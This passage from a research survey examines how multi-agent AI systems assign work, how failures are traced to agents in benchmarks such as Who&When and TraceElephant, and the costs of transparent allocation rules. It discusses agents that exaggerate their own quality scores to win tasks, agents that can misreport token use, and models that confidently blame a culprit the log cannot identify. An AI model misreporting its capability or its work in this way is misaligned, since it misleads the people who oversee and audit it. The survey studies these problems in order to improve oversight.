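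The shop could keep the invoice in a separate, restricted file and put only the invoice's hash in the record. An auditor with access to the file could confirm that it was the original invoice, and the shop could later delete the file without breaking the chain of records. A hash alone wouldn't hide a short entry such as the amount. There are only 25,000 possible amounts from one cent to $250, so anyone could compute the hash of each and see which one matched. The shop would have to add a long random number to the amount before computing the hash, and delete that number when it deletes the amount.

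Deleting a field that the policy depends on makes the policy undecidable again. If a customer can dispute a refund for two years and the shop deletes amounts after six months, then for the last eighteen months the shop can't show that it followed its own rule. The retention period for each field should therefore depend on how long someone can still raise a question that can't be answered without it.

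Firms also want to protect their methods and suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on how much the client can see, from only a signal that the agent is still running to the agent's full internal state. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data behind it. In principle, the vendor of a secret routing formula could prove that the formula had picked the cheap policy agent for a $240 claim. These proofs take extra computing, and the auditor still wouldn't know from them whether the formula was sensible.

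## Tests of tracing a failure to an agent

Even a complete record is useful only if someone can work out from it what went wrong. Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. To test automated methods for this task, researchers collect failed runs and ask experts to label the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They then give the unlabeled logs to the method, usually a language model, and count how often its answers match the experts' labels.

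Who&When, from May 2025, was the first benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems to the responsible agent and the step at fault. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The step is harder to identify partly because there are more steps than agents, and a team of four agents can easily take thirty steps.

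A method can name the right step in some runs without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated how often fixed rules would do this on the Who&When runs. Always naming the first step is right in 16% of the runs where a program assembled the team, and always naming the last step is right in 12% of the runs where people designed the team. Using the better rule for each group would have found about as many steps as the best early method did.

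### Full records against partial ones

The Who&When logs record what the agents produced but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer with only such a log couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. In the refund shop, such a log would show that the policy agent approved the claim, but not whether it had seen the invoice.

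Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, appeared in April 2026 and contains 220 failures from three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, supplied 85, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, supplied 91. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Chen and colleagues treat its planning and its tool use as separate components so that a failure still has more than one possible source.

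Each record includes the inputs and outputs of every step, the calls to outside tools, and what Chen and colleagues call metadata: the task instruction, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. The default method is an agent built on GPT-4o that can list all the outputs, open the input to any step and then submit an answer. It is also given the correct answer to the task that the system failed, or told whether the repaired software passed its tests.

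| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

With the full record, the method identifies the correct agent in 65.9% of cases and the correct step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues describe the rise in step accuracy from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct as a ratio, but the method still identifies the wrong step in about seven cases in ten. Without the correct answer to the task, its accuracy is 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

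They also tried replaying the runs. The method generates up to three possible mistakes and, for each, what the agent should have produced instead. It reruns the system up to that step, changes the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks whether behaviour improves over the next three steps. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%, about seven more correct runs out of 220, and barely changed agent accuracy. The replay stops long before the end of the task, so it can show that a correction improved the next few steps but not that it would have prevented the failure.

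### What knowing the roles adds

The second row of the table, where only the metadata is removed, is the most relevant to allocation because much of the metadata describes which agents were in the system and what each was for. Removing it lowered the method's score by nine points for the agent and seven for the step, or roughly 20 and 15 runs. A simpler method, in which GPT-4o reads the whole record at once, lost seven points on both measures. This is the nearest available test of whether knowing how work was assigned helps people trace a failure, and the result is encouraging.

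The metadata helped much less when the inputs were missing, raising accuracy by only two points on each measure, or about four runs, which could easily be luck. Knowing an agent's role seems to help most when one also knows what inputs the agent received. If the shop's auditor couldn't tell whether the policy agent had received the invoice, she would learn little from knowing that its job was to compare amounts with invoices.

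This is still not a test of a published allocation rule. Chen and colleagues removed the task instruction along with the roster, so some of the loss may come from not knowing the system's task. The roster gives each agent's purpose, but not why the orchestrator chose that agent for a particular piece of work. Captain-Agent may have no allocation rule to publish, because a model puts together a new team each time. The people who wrote the labels had seen the metadata and took the agents' roles into account, so a method without that information was bound to match their labels less often.

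A proper test would give investigators the same failed runs with and without the rule and its allocation record. It should include many failures that began with a bad assignment. In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, often because they split the task badly or picked an unsuitable agent. An open rule might help most in these cases, but Chen and colleagues don't separately report how removing the metadata affected the tracing of these failures.

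Failures caused by bad task assignments may also be the hardest to trace. In Magentic-One, the decisive steps cluster early in the run, when the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. Tracing accuracy in these runs was 8% for decisive steps in the first third and 52% for those in the last third. A bad assignment may look reasonable until another agent fails much later.

### One log, several culprits

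Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and they blame whichever agent acted at that step. If a later agent is responsible for catching an error, the system can still recover, so failure isn't inevitable until that agent misses it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier responsible for catching it lets it through two steps later, they blame the verifier.

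The lamp refund shows how much depends on this. The log has three lines: the reading agent enters $480 on the form, the policy agent approves the claim, and the payment agent pays $480. The culprit changes with the duties that the shop assigned beforehand:

| Who had to check the amount | Culprit under the convention |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Reading agent |
| The policy agent, against the invoice | Policy agent |
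| The payment agent, against the customer's request | Payment agent |

The outputs are the same in every row, so no method could give the right answer in all three cases from the outputs alone. A method would also need information about who had the duty, which an allocation record can supply.

If both the policy agent and the payment agent had to check the amount, the convention would attribute the failure to the payment agent alone, because the system could still have recovered after the policy agent's mistake. Under the counterfactual definitions discussed earlier, both would be responsible. The benchmark therefore has a single responsible agent for each failure partly because of the convention it uses.

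The convention also gives firms a reason to argue over duties. The vendor of the reading agent would benefit if the shop added a checker after it, because the checker would take the blame for the reading agent's errors. That would be unfair if the checker couldn't see the invoice. Yazdanpanah and colleagues avoid this problem by holding an agent responsible for a task only if it is able to do it.

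Other benchmarks use other conventions. In Who&When, the correct answer is the earliest mistake that led to the failure, which would be the reading agent's in every row of the table. A method can therefore read a log correctly and still score badly because it assigns blame by a different convention. Naagarajan and Streif found direct evidence of this in runs where customer-service agents gave up before finishing. When they told a language model, Mistral-Small-24B, that the decisive step in such runs was the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

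### How far the experts agree

Three people with experience of building such systems labelled the TraceElephant failures. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement before any discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − D/E, where D is the disagreement among the labellers and E is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so the labellers disagreed about steps 36% as much as they would have by chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, but another three experts might have settled on different labels.

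*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that it is a mistake to look for a single culprit. Three experts independently went through 289 runs, marked every step that helped cause the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, so they find fault with different steps. The paper reports that language models, when asked several times, give a range of answers that matches the experts' quite well, and concludes that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are.

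This criticism of the labels is fair. It also suggests that written procedures could reduce disagreement between analysts by showing them which approach the agents were meant to take, though In and colleagues didn't test this.

Sometimes there may be no decisive step to find. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to search 596 failures by agents handling simulated airline and retail customers for an action that made the correct result impossible to reach. They found such an action in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while it could still have succeeded, and the benchmark labels the point where it did so. On the retail runs, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. When they kept only the failures with a verified decisive step, that rule did little better than chance. When an agent stops early, it makes more sense to ask whose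 job it was to continue, which again depends on how the system assigned the work.

The share of failures with a verified step varies widely. It was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks, so these low figures don't apply to agents in general.

### Newer models and methods

The best current models do much better on Who&When than those of 2025. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published in October 2026, simply asked several of them to find the failing step:

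| Model | Program-built teams: agent | Program-built teams: step | Hand-designed team: agent | Hand-designed team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply that the first group had only 63 test logs and the second only 28, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the hand-designed team is a single log. But the improvement since 2025 is too large to be luck, and the recent scores are well above what the rules that don't read the logs would get.

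Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activations of seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the failing step from these activations. On the program-built teams, the probes found 37% to 48% of the failing steps, depending on the model, while none of the models found more than 24% when asked directly. In a further experiment, the researchers identified the parts of each model that tended to focus on the failing step and used them to steer its answer. The models then identified 22% to 38% of the steps correctly.

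Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the failure than their answers show. They may be right, but the probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled failures. A probe could have learned where in a run the labellers tend to mark the mistake, as well as what a mistake looks like. An auditor would also find a probe's answer hard to use, because it comes with no reasoning to challenge.

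Other researchers have built tools for this task. *AgenTracer* is a model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on runs that they had replayed or deliberately damaged, and report that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that removes irrelevant steps from the log before a method reads it. The filter improved all six methods tested, and the best combination reached 72.3% accuracy for the agent and 50.0% for the step. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a method that works without generating text, and reports better step accuracy than methods based on language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them.

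StepFinder also adjusts its scores for a step's position in the run. This may help on the benchmark, but it relies on the kind of regularity that Naagarajan and Streif warn about, because a new system's failures may occur at different positions. They compared methods with the best rule that picks a step without reading the log. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the methods they ran themselves on agent logs was clearly better than that rule. Several published systems were clearly better, and the best of them had found 52% of the steps on the program-built teams, compared with 16% for always naming the first step.

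Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then introducing a fault. *VERSE* (2026) reports results for 1,354 similar runs. The method's first choice was the right type of fault 62.0% of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9% of the time. On 208 natural failures, it picked a step flagged by human labellers in 22.6% of cases. In and colleagues are therefore only partly right. Ambiguous labels make methods look worse, but this method often missed the step even when the right answer was certain.

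### When the log can't settle it

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) studied which parts of a log a method needs to trace a failure. Zhu and Pu built 216 faulty runs in which a component picks a reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong at the time, and later components update that record without making any mistakes themselves, much as the payment agent correctly paid the amount on the form.

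With the full log, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol traced 97.2% of these faults to the exact step, while Qwen 3.7 Max traced 33.8%. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that fit two common monitoring standards, all five models in the study could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. In a further test, removing the content of the faulty choice reduced every model's accuracy at finding the origin to zero. A shop with ordinary monitoring software might therefore know at once that a refund had gone wrong but have no way to find out which step caused the error.

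The models also found more of the origins when the log identified the components. With a reduced log that included the components' names, roles and types, they found 86% to 100% of the origins, compared with 6% to 62% without that information. This supports the TraceElephant result on metadata, although the faults were artificial and the models still had no information about why each component had received its task.

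The same models did far worse on 218 of the TraceElephant failures, finding the right component in 16.1% to 41.7% of cases and the right step in 9.6% to 24.3%. Even with newer models, these scores are lower than GPT-4o's in the original study, probably in part because Zhu and Pu cut long inputs to 3,000 characters.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs whose visible logs were identical although the faults began in different places. The only correct answer is that the log doesn't show where the fault began, and the models had been instructed to say so in such cases. When the logs were detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named a culprit 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and GPT-5.5 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced these errors to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but had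 no effect on the other two. The three refund cases above have the same structure, so a confident answer from one of these models about who had the duty to check could be just a guess.

### From a faulty step to a person who answers

On this evidence, a shop that stores inputs and roles as well as outputs will find the cause of a failure more often. It could reasonably use a language model to suggest which steps a person should check first. It shouldn't withhold a vendor's fee because a model identified the vendor's agent as the cause. At the default method's accuracy on TraceElephant, the agent identified would be wrong about one time in three, and the step would usually be wrong too.

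Even a perfect method would not identify the people involved, because the correct label in these benchmarks is a step or component within the run. If nobody had to check the amount of the lamp refund, the correct label is the reading agent. The operations manager and the developer don't appear in the run's log. An investigator could find the manager through the allocation record, if it names the rule's owner, but she would have to keep looking after using the method to identify the agent.

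## Experiments on what transparent rules cost

An allocation record helps investigators trace failures, but a shop may hesitate to keep one and publish the rule behind it. Agents that know how the shop picks them could game the rule. Writing and checking records takes time and money. A rule that outsiders can inspect may also be too rigid to send each job to the best agent for it.

### Agents that exaggerate

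Many routers choose agents by a quality score, which the agents often supply. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated what happens when some agents exaggerate. The ten agents had a true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02, and the other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Each routing rule handled 100 tasks, and the quality of each result was the chosen agent's true quality plus a little random noise.

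| Routing rule | Average quality | Tasks sent to an exaggerating agent | Tasks sent to the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.68 | 25% | 6% |
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% | 0% |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

The router that used the agents' claims did worse than the one that ignored them, a result Prakash calls the provenance paradox. Random choice gives, on average, the mean quality of the pool. Choosing by claims gives the quality of whichever agent makes the highest claim, so this method does worse than chance exactly when that agent is below average in quality. If an agent with a true quality of 0.80 claimed 0.99, it would win every job, and the results would still be better than chance in this pool.

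The paradox therefore depends on who exaggerates and by how much. Prakash varied the share of agents that exaggerated from 10% to 70%, the size of the exaggeration, and the size of the pool. Choosing agents by their claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. It never did as well as choosing by true scores.

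The bottom row of the table, which Prakash calls "attested" routing, is an upper limit. The simulated router reads each agent's true quality, which no real examiner can do. The paper reports an effect size (the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread) of 9.51 for this row against random choice, but the averages and spreads in the paper give about 2.2. The reported figure may have come from comparing true scores with claimed ones, which gives about 10.

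Prakash then tested three real models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku with a prompt that restricted it to one or two sentences. The restricted copy's claimed quality was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for Sonnet and 0.80 for the ordinary Haiku. On ten reasoning tasks, each marked out of 10, routing by claims always picked the restricted copy and averaged 8.90. Random choice and verified routing, which always picked Sonnet, both averaged 9.30, a total of four marks more over the ten tasks. Sonnet also marked the answers, so under verified routing it marked only its own.

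These results don't measure the downside of publishing a rule, because the exaggerating agents made the same claims regardless of what they read. An agent can also guess that high scores win work without seeing the formula, so keeping it secret would have offered little protection.

Publishing a rule matters more when the rule has an exact threshold. A customer who reads that claims up to $250 get a lighter check could split a $480 claim into two of $240. The shop could show the threshold only to its auditor, or it could add up all claims on the same order before applying it. Adding up the claims is better because it removes the reward for splitting.

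To counter exaggeration, Prakash proposes labeling each score with its source: the agent's own claim, the system's record of its past work, a trusted third party, or an outside benchmark. A router can then ignore scores based only on the agent's claims. Each label covers one skill, because an agent with test results for programming may have none for creative writing. Labels also need a date, since the vendor may have changed the model after the test. Prakash supplies only the labels, so someone still has to test the agents and sign for the results.

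A marketplace can also rely on track records. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which agents bid for tasks and a trained model ranks them by skills, price, credit and fit with the user's constraints. An evaluator marks finished work from 0 to 10, and the marks feed into the agent's credit score, so an agent can't raise its credit by describing itself more favourably. It could still learn to tailor its work to the evaluator. And if new identities are easy to create, an agent with a bad record could return under another name.

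### What contracts and checks cost

Prakash also proposes delegation contracts, terms passed along with a task. In one example, an agent must summarise a quarterly report in at most 300 words and include the revenue figures. The contract allows 6,000 tokens and 5 cents, sets a deadline, bans speculative projections and limits how far the agent can pass the work on.

The contract also specifies what happens if the agent breaks these terms. Under a "fail closed" policy, the delegator rejects the result but keeps it for inspection. Under "fail open", it accepts the result and logs the violation. If the agent uses 8,200 tokens under a fail-closed contract, the delegator receives a contract violation error with the summary attached. The delegator can then accept the summary anyway or try a cheaper agent.

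Other errors are labeled too, for example as a lack of capability or a failed connection, and each label has a standard response. The labels would help an auditor separate reassignments that raise questions about the original choice of agent, such as when the first agent lacked the skill, from those that don't, such as when the network failed.

In the lamp case, the shop could have listed "the amount matches the invoice" among the policy agent's success criteria. An investigator would then know what the shop had asked of that agent. But the $480 would still have gone through, because the software checks only the deadline and the budget, and both would have been met. The success criteria are free text that no program verifies. Nothing enforces the limit on delegating work further, and an agent can misreport how many tokens it used.

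The contract adds 525 bytes to a 972-byte message. Checking it takes 0.45 microseconds, which is negligible, as are the 8.3 milliseconds that Aegis adds to a tool call. But finding out whether an agent deserves its quality score takes far more work than comparing a date with a deadline, and Prakash doesn't measure that work.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) gives an idea of that cost. Its system assesses each new model by running it once on 55,676 test questions. Wu and Lu consider this inexpensive because the results can be reused for every later task, which is reasonable for a firm with millions of requests. A shop with a few hundred refunds a week could use a much smaller test. If an agent gets 90% of 500 old refund claims right, its true accuracy on such claims is probably between 87% and 93%. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the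 model, but not for each refund, so the test could be worthwhile even for tasks below Tomašev and colleagues' complexity floor.

### Fixed and learned allocation

Wu and Lu also compared fixed ways of dividing work with learned ones, testing six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, planning, multi-step reasoning, and tool use.

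Their own system, DeOrch, separates planning from the choice of workers. A planning model, trained by reinforcement learning, splits the job into parts without information about which workers are available. It then receives a summary of how well the pool of workers suits each part, and sets how many workers should handle that part and how they should work together, for example by debating or reviewing each other's answers. A separate matcher picks the workers. For each part, it finds the most similar test questions and scores every worker by the weighted share of those questions the worker answered correctly.

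| Method | How it divides the work | Average score | Calls to workers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model alone | Fixed | 39.2 | 1.00 | 1,859 |
| Strongest model, three rounds of revision | Fixed | 42.4 | 4.00 | 14,106 |
| All six answer, strongest combines | Fixed | 46.0 | 7.00 | 25,859 |
| DeOrch with an untrained planner | Model's judgement | 38.3 | 4.92 | 12,867 |
| DeOrch with a larger untrained planner | Model's judgement | 36.6 | 4.67 | 11,479 |
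| Conductor | Learned | 44.0 | 6.16 | 22,458 |
| MAS-Orchestra | Learned | 49.1 | 5.63 | 17,250 |
| DeOrch | Learned | 51.5 | 5.35 | 14,577 |

DeOrch beat the best fixed method by 5.5 points and used 44% fewer tokens. But freedom to choose wasn't enough by itself, since the system did worse with untrained planners than one model working alone, and Conductor did worse than the rule of having every model answer. Wu and Lu reran Conductor after retraining it to direct these six small models instead of the powerful ones it originally directed, so its score is weak evidence of how the original performs.

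Learned allocation can also go out of date. Wu and Lu replaced the workers with four models that none of the orchestrators had seen, without any retraining. Conductor averaged 40.9, about the same as the strongest new model alone (40.8). Having all four models answer gave 47.5, and DeOrch scored 50.2. Conductor had learned during training which workers to use, whereas DeOrch only had to run the new models on its test questions.

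DeOrch kept much of its advantage when Wu and Lu simplified it to use exactly one worker for each part of the job. Its score fell from 51.5 to 50.4, and its calls fell from 5.35 to 1.68. Many operators would accept that trade even if they didn't care about auditing.

Wu and Lu also tested a matcher that keeps learning from results. On a separate set of tasks, its score rose from 51.3 to 52.9 after 15,000 examples. A frozen matcher is easier to audit, but freezing it gives up roughly those 1.6 points. The operator could keep the gain and still audit assignments by saving the learning matcher's state at each one. The saved state would have to include a random draw, because the matcher samples from the plausible adjustments to its scores before each job.

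The simplest rule, which always picks the strongest worker, got 68.3% of single questions right, close to the matcher's 70.2%. On questions from sources that the test set lacked, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. A perfect choice of worker would have reached 87.2% on those questions, so better allocation could raise accuracy a great deal if someone finds a way to do it.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, let the orchestrator create its agents as it goes. For each subtask it writes an instruction, selects the background information to pass on, and picks the tools and the model. They tested this on general research questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 71.6% on average, against 49.5% for the best of four rival frameworks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the lead was only 58.4% to 54.8%. (The abstract gives the relative improvement with Gemini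 as 16.28%, but these averages imply about 45%.)

AOrchestra's gains don't isolate the effect of flexible roles. Claude Code was the only comparison system that represented agents with fixed roles, and it solved 22% to 25% of the software repairs. A basic single agent using the same models solved 63% to 64%, so something other than fixed roles probably lowered Claude Code's score. On the command-line tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, AOrchestra beat Claude Code by 1.4 points, or one task in 70.

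Training the orchestrator on expert examples raised its score on the research questions by 11.5 points. Repeatedly rewriting its instructions after past runs raised the score by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

AOrchestra's assignments are hard to predict, but a program could easily log them because every new agent consists of four explicit items. An auditor would then know exactly what each agent had received, which is important for tracing failures.

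In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the division of work fixed and trained the agents in three workflows. In the first, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back. In the second, three models answer and a fourth combines the results. In the third, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each attempt a solution, and a synthesizer produces the final answer.

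Training improved all of these workflows. On mathematics, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the generator and evaluator's score rose from 28.7% to 57.6%. But training the same model to work alone raised its score from 25.9% to 49.9%. When Zeng and colleagues put this solo-trained model into every role, it matched or beat the trained versions of the other two workflows. Only the generator and evaluator, each with its own training, did better, and not in every test. Much of what an orchestrated team gains from training may therefore come from better workers.

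The evaluator had mostly learned to send back answers that ran out of space. A fixed rule, "retry every unfinished answer", did as well as the trained evaluator, within the noise of the test, for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but not for those with 0.6 billion. An operator could publish that rule in one sentence. The result may not carry over to larger models. Zeng and colleagues also trained each version only once, and their limit of 5,120 tokens per mathematics answer made unfinished answers common.

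### Matching that an auditor can rerun

In *WorkflowOps* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model still splits the job into three to seven parts, but a calculation assigns them to agents. A small embedding model turns each agent's written description and each part's written requirement into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Each part goes to the agent whose list is closest to its own. If no agent has a similarity score of at least 0.45, the system can create a new one.

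The system also keeps a table of how often one agent's work has directly followed another's. It uses the table to order the work and to decide which agents see each other's results, not to choose the agents. Suppose the shop's reading agent was directly followed by another agent 50 times in past workflows, and 40 of those times it was the policy agent. The entry is 40/50 = 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the system links the two whenever the policy agent comes later in the plan, even if the planner didn't specify a link.

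Anyone can read such a table, but an auditor who sees an entry of 0.8 needs to know whether it came from real handovers. In the experiments, the "history" consisted of about 65 synthetic workflows, and a language model guesses the entries for each new agent.

On 300 mixed problems in programming, mathematics and question answering, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, WorkflowOps solved 89.0%. The best rival, MetaAgent, solved 75.1%, though it did better on question answering. Cheng and colleagues then changed one component at a time:

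| Version | Solved, steps in sequence | Solved, steps in parallel where possible | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.0% | 89.0% | 43,600 |
| No table of past handovers | 82.5% | 84.0% | 41,200 |
| No new agents | 85.3% | 85.0% | 15,900 |
| A language model does the matching | 84.0% | 85.3% | 48,000 |
| Matching by shared words | 78.5% | 76.0% | 43,000 |

Making the matching repeatable does not seem to have hurt performance. The full system beat the version in which a language model did the matching, but that version also created no new agents. The language-model version is more fairly compared with the one that used the calculation and also created no new agents. It solved four fewer problems in sequence and one more in parallel, and it used three times as many tokens.

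Making the matching readable may hurt performance more. An auditor can rerun an embedding match and get the same agent, but she can't tell from the 384 numbers why two phrases count as close. When the system matches by shared words, she can see which words in the requirement also appear in the agent's description. That version scored 8.5 points lower in sequence and 13 lower in parallel. Some of the loss could come from the 0.45 threshold, which may suit embeddings better than word matching.

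WorkflowOps logs the plan, the assignments, the time and outcome of each step, and previews of the inputs and outputs. Previews may not be enough, since methods for tracing failures did much worse without full inputs. The system also created 3.5 new agents per problem on average, so an auditor who reruns an old match needs the list of agents as it stood at the time. An operator can avoid this with a frozen mode. Results from the version with no new agents suggest that freezing would lower performance by 1.7 to 4 points and use nearly two thirds fewer tokens.

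### A readable formula with learned inputs

Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026), in *PROGROUTER*, combine an explicit formula with learned predictions. A coordinating model decides which role acts next, such as analyst or coder, and ProgRouter picks the language model to play it. It gives each candidate model m a score and chooses the highest:

score(m) = V × (1 − g) × ŷ(m) − cost penalties

g is the progress on the job so far, from 0 to 1, and ŷ(m) is the further progress the router predicts if m takes the next step. V sets how much quality counts relative to the penalties, which depend on the time and energy m would use, how much of this job's budget has been used, and how far earlier jobs went over budget.

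Suppose V is 1. A small model has an expected gain of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.02, and a large one has 0.25 and 0.10. When the job is 20% done, the small model scores 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.06 and the large one scores 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.10, so the large model gets the step. At 80% done, with the same gains and penalties, the small model scores 0 and the large one scores −0.05, so the small model gets the step.

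An auditor with all these numbers could reproduce the router's choice, but a customer might not like the explanation. The penalties include earlier overuse, so two identical refund claims could go to different models just because other customers' claims had used too much energy that morning. The router also picks some models at random while it learns. A shop would have to mark those choices in its records, and somebody would have to take responsibility for experimenting on real refunds.

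The expected gain, ŷ, is the least transparent part. One predictor uses explicit facts, such as the share of subtasks completed, recent progress and which models have already worked on the job. Another uses an embedding of a summary that the coordinating model writes. A third model combines the two.

The full router solved 93.0% of 164 programming tasks. With only the explicit facts, it solved 90.9%, a difference of three or four tasks, and used 8% less energy. This comparison comes close to measuring how much performance is lost by dropping an input that outsiders can't interpret. The simpler version still relies on a collection of decision trees, so an auditor could more easily check which facts went in than follow how they produced the prediction.

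A fixed rule of always using the largest Qwen 3.5 model did better still on those tasks, solving 97.1% of them with 13% more energy than the full router. On a second set of programming tasks, it solved 93.9% against ProgRouter's 79.4%, using 42% more energy. It exceeded Li and colleagues' energy budgets by 13% on the first set and 7% on the second. An operator that loses more from wrong answers than it spends on electricity would probably raise the budget and use the fixed rule. The case for flexible routing is stronger on mathematics, where the most accurate single model solved 92.2% of problems against ProgRouter's 84.3% but used more than four times the energy.

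### The cost of rigidity and the cost of openness

Most of these comparisons change what the allocation rule can do, and few change how much outsiders can see. The two can vary independently, since a vendor can keep a fixed table secret or publish the rules of an auction. DeOrch's 5.5-point lead over the best fixed method measures the performance lost by using a fixed rule. A company would have to accept that loss to be open only if openness required the fixed method. DeOrch's matcher suggests that it often doesn't, because an auditor with the stored test results could recompute the choice of worker. Keeping better records can even improve performance if the system acts on them, as iCORE-Audit did.

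Transparency has drawbacks, which depend on what the shop makes transparent. Publishing a formula doesn't change which agent it selects for the same inputs. Problems arise when people and agents react, such as when a vendor inflates its scores, a customer splits a claim or a rival copies the method. If the shop owns all its agents and customers can't influence the inputs, publishing should do almost no harm. Logging takes time and storage and creates privacy risks. Unlike publishing or logging, requiring choices to be repeatable restricts the rule itself, because it excludes judgements that nobody can reproduce.

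To measure these costs, a researcher could take one allocator, one set of agents and one set of tasks, and switch each kind of openness on and off:

| | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agents' owners learn only which jobs they won | The owners can read the rule, the scores and the thresholds |
| Logging | The system stores only the final results | The system stores a full allocation record before work starts |
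| Repeatable choices | A language model picks the agent directly | The same model, with its version and random numbers saved, scores each agent, and a fixed program picks the highest |

This gives eight versions of the system. The agents would need different owners who earn money from each job and can change their claims between rounds, because otherwise nobody could react to the disclosure. The researcher would compare how many tasks each version solves, what it costs, how long it takes and how much work goes to agents that exaggerate. She could also give investigators the failed runs from each version and count how often they find the cause, to measure the benefit to the shop. None of the teams above ran such an experiment.

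Such an experiment would have to be large. If the allocator solves about 85% of tasks, reliably detecting a two-point drop takes roughly 5,000 runs with a given switch on and 5,000 with it off. Each run counts towards all three comparisons, so about 1,250 runs of each version would be enough, and fewer if every version did the same tasks. With only 300 tasks on each side, as in the WorkflowOps tests, a simple comparison would miss a six-point drop about half the time. Of the WorkflowOps versions compared above, only the one that matches by shared words lost more than six points.

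## Deployed systems, surveys and incidents

Researchers can inspect every part of the systems they build for experiments, but buyers of a finished product see only what its provider shows them. The fullest public account of how a large group of AI agents divided their work comes from an unplanned incident in July 2026.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic says the research feature of its assistant, Claude, uses a lead agent to coordinate the work and delegate parts of it to specialised subagents, which work in parallel. The lead agent first analyses the user's question and plans a strategy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Anthropic says the design suits jobs with many parts that can run at once, more information than one model can hold, or many tools. It is less suited to jobs where the agents must all share the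 same context or depend heavily on one another. In 2025, Anthropic also said that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time".

OpenAI describes its own models similarly in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026). When OpenAI switches on a collaboration tool, a model can launch a few subagents, give them parts of the job and exchange information with them.

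Both companies therefore leave the allocation to a model's judgement, so a customer can't predict which subagent will get which part of a question.

What the customer can log depends on who runs the orchestrator. If the refund shop writes its own orchestrator and rents only the models, it can store every assignment, because each one passes through its software. If the provider runs the whole team, the shop can store only its request, the answer and whatever steps the provider chooses to return. Logs of A2A messages help only partly, because they lack a standard chain of signatures to prove who delegated what.

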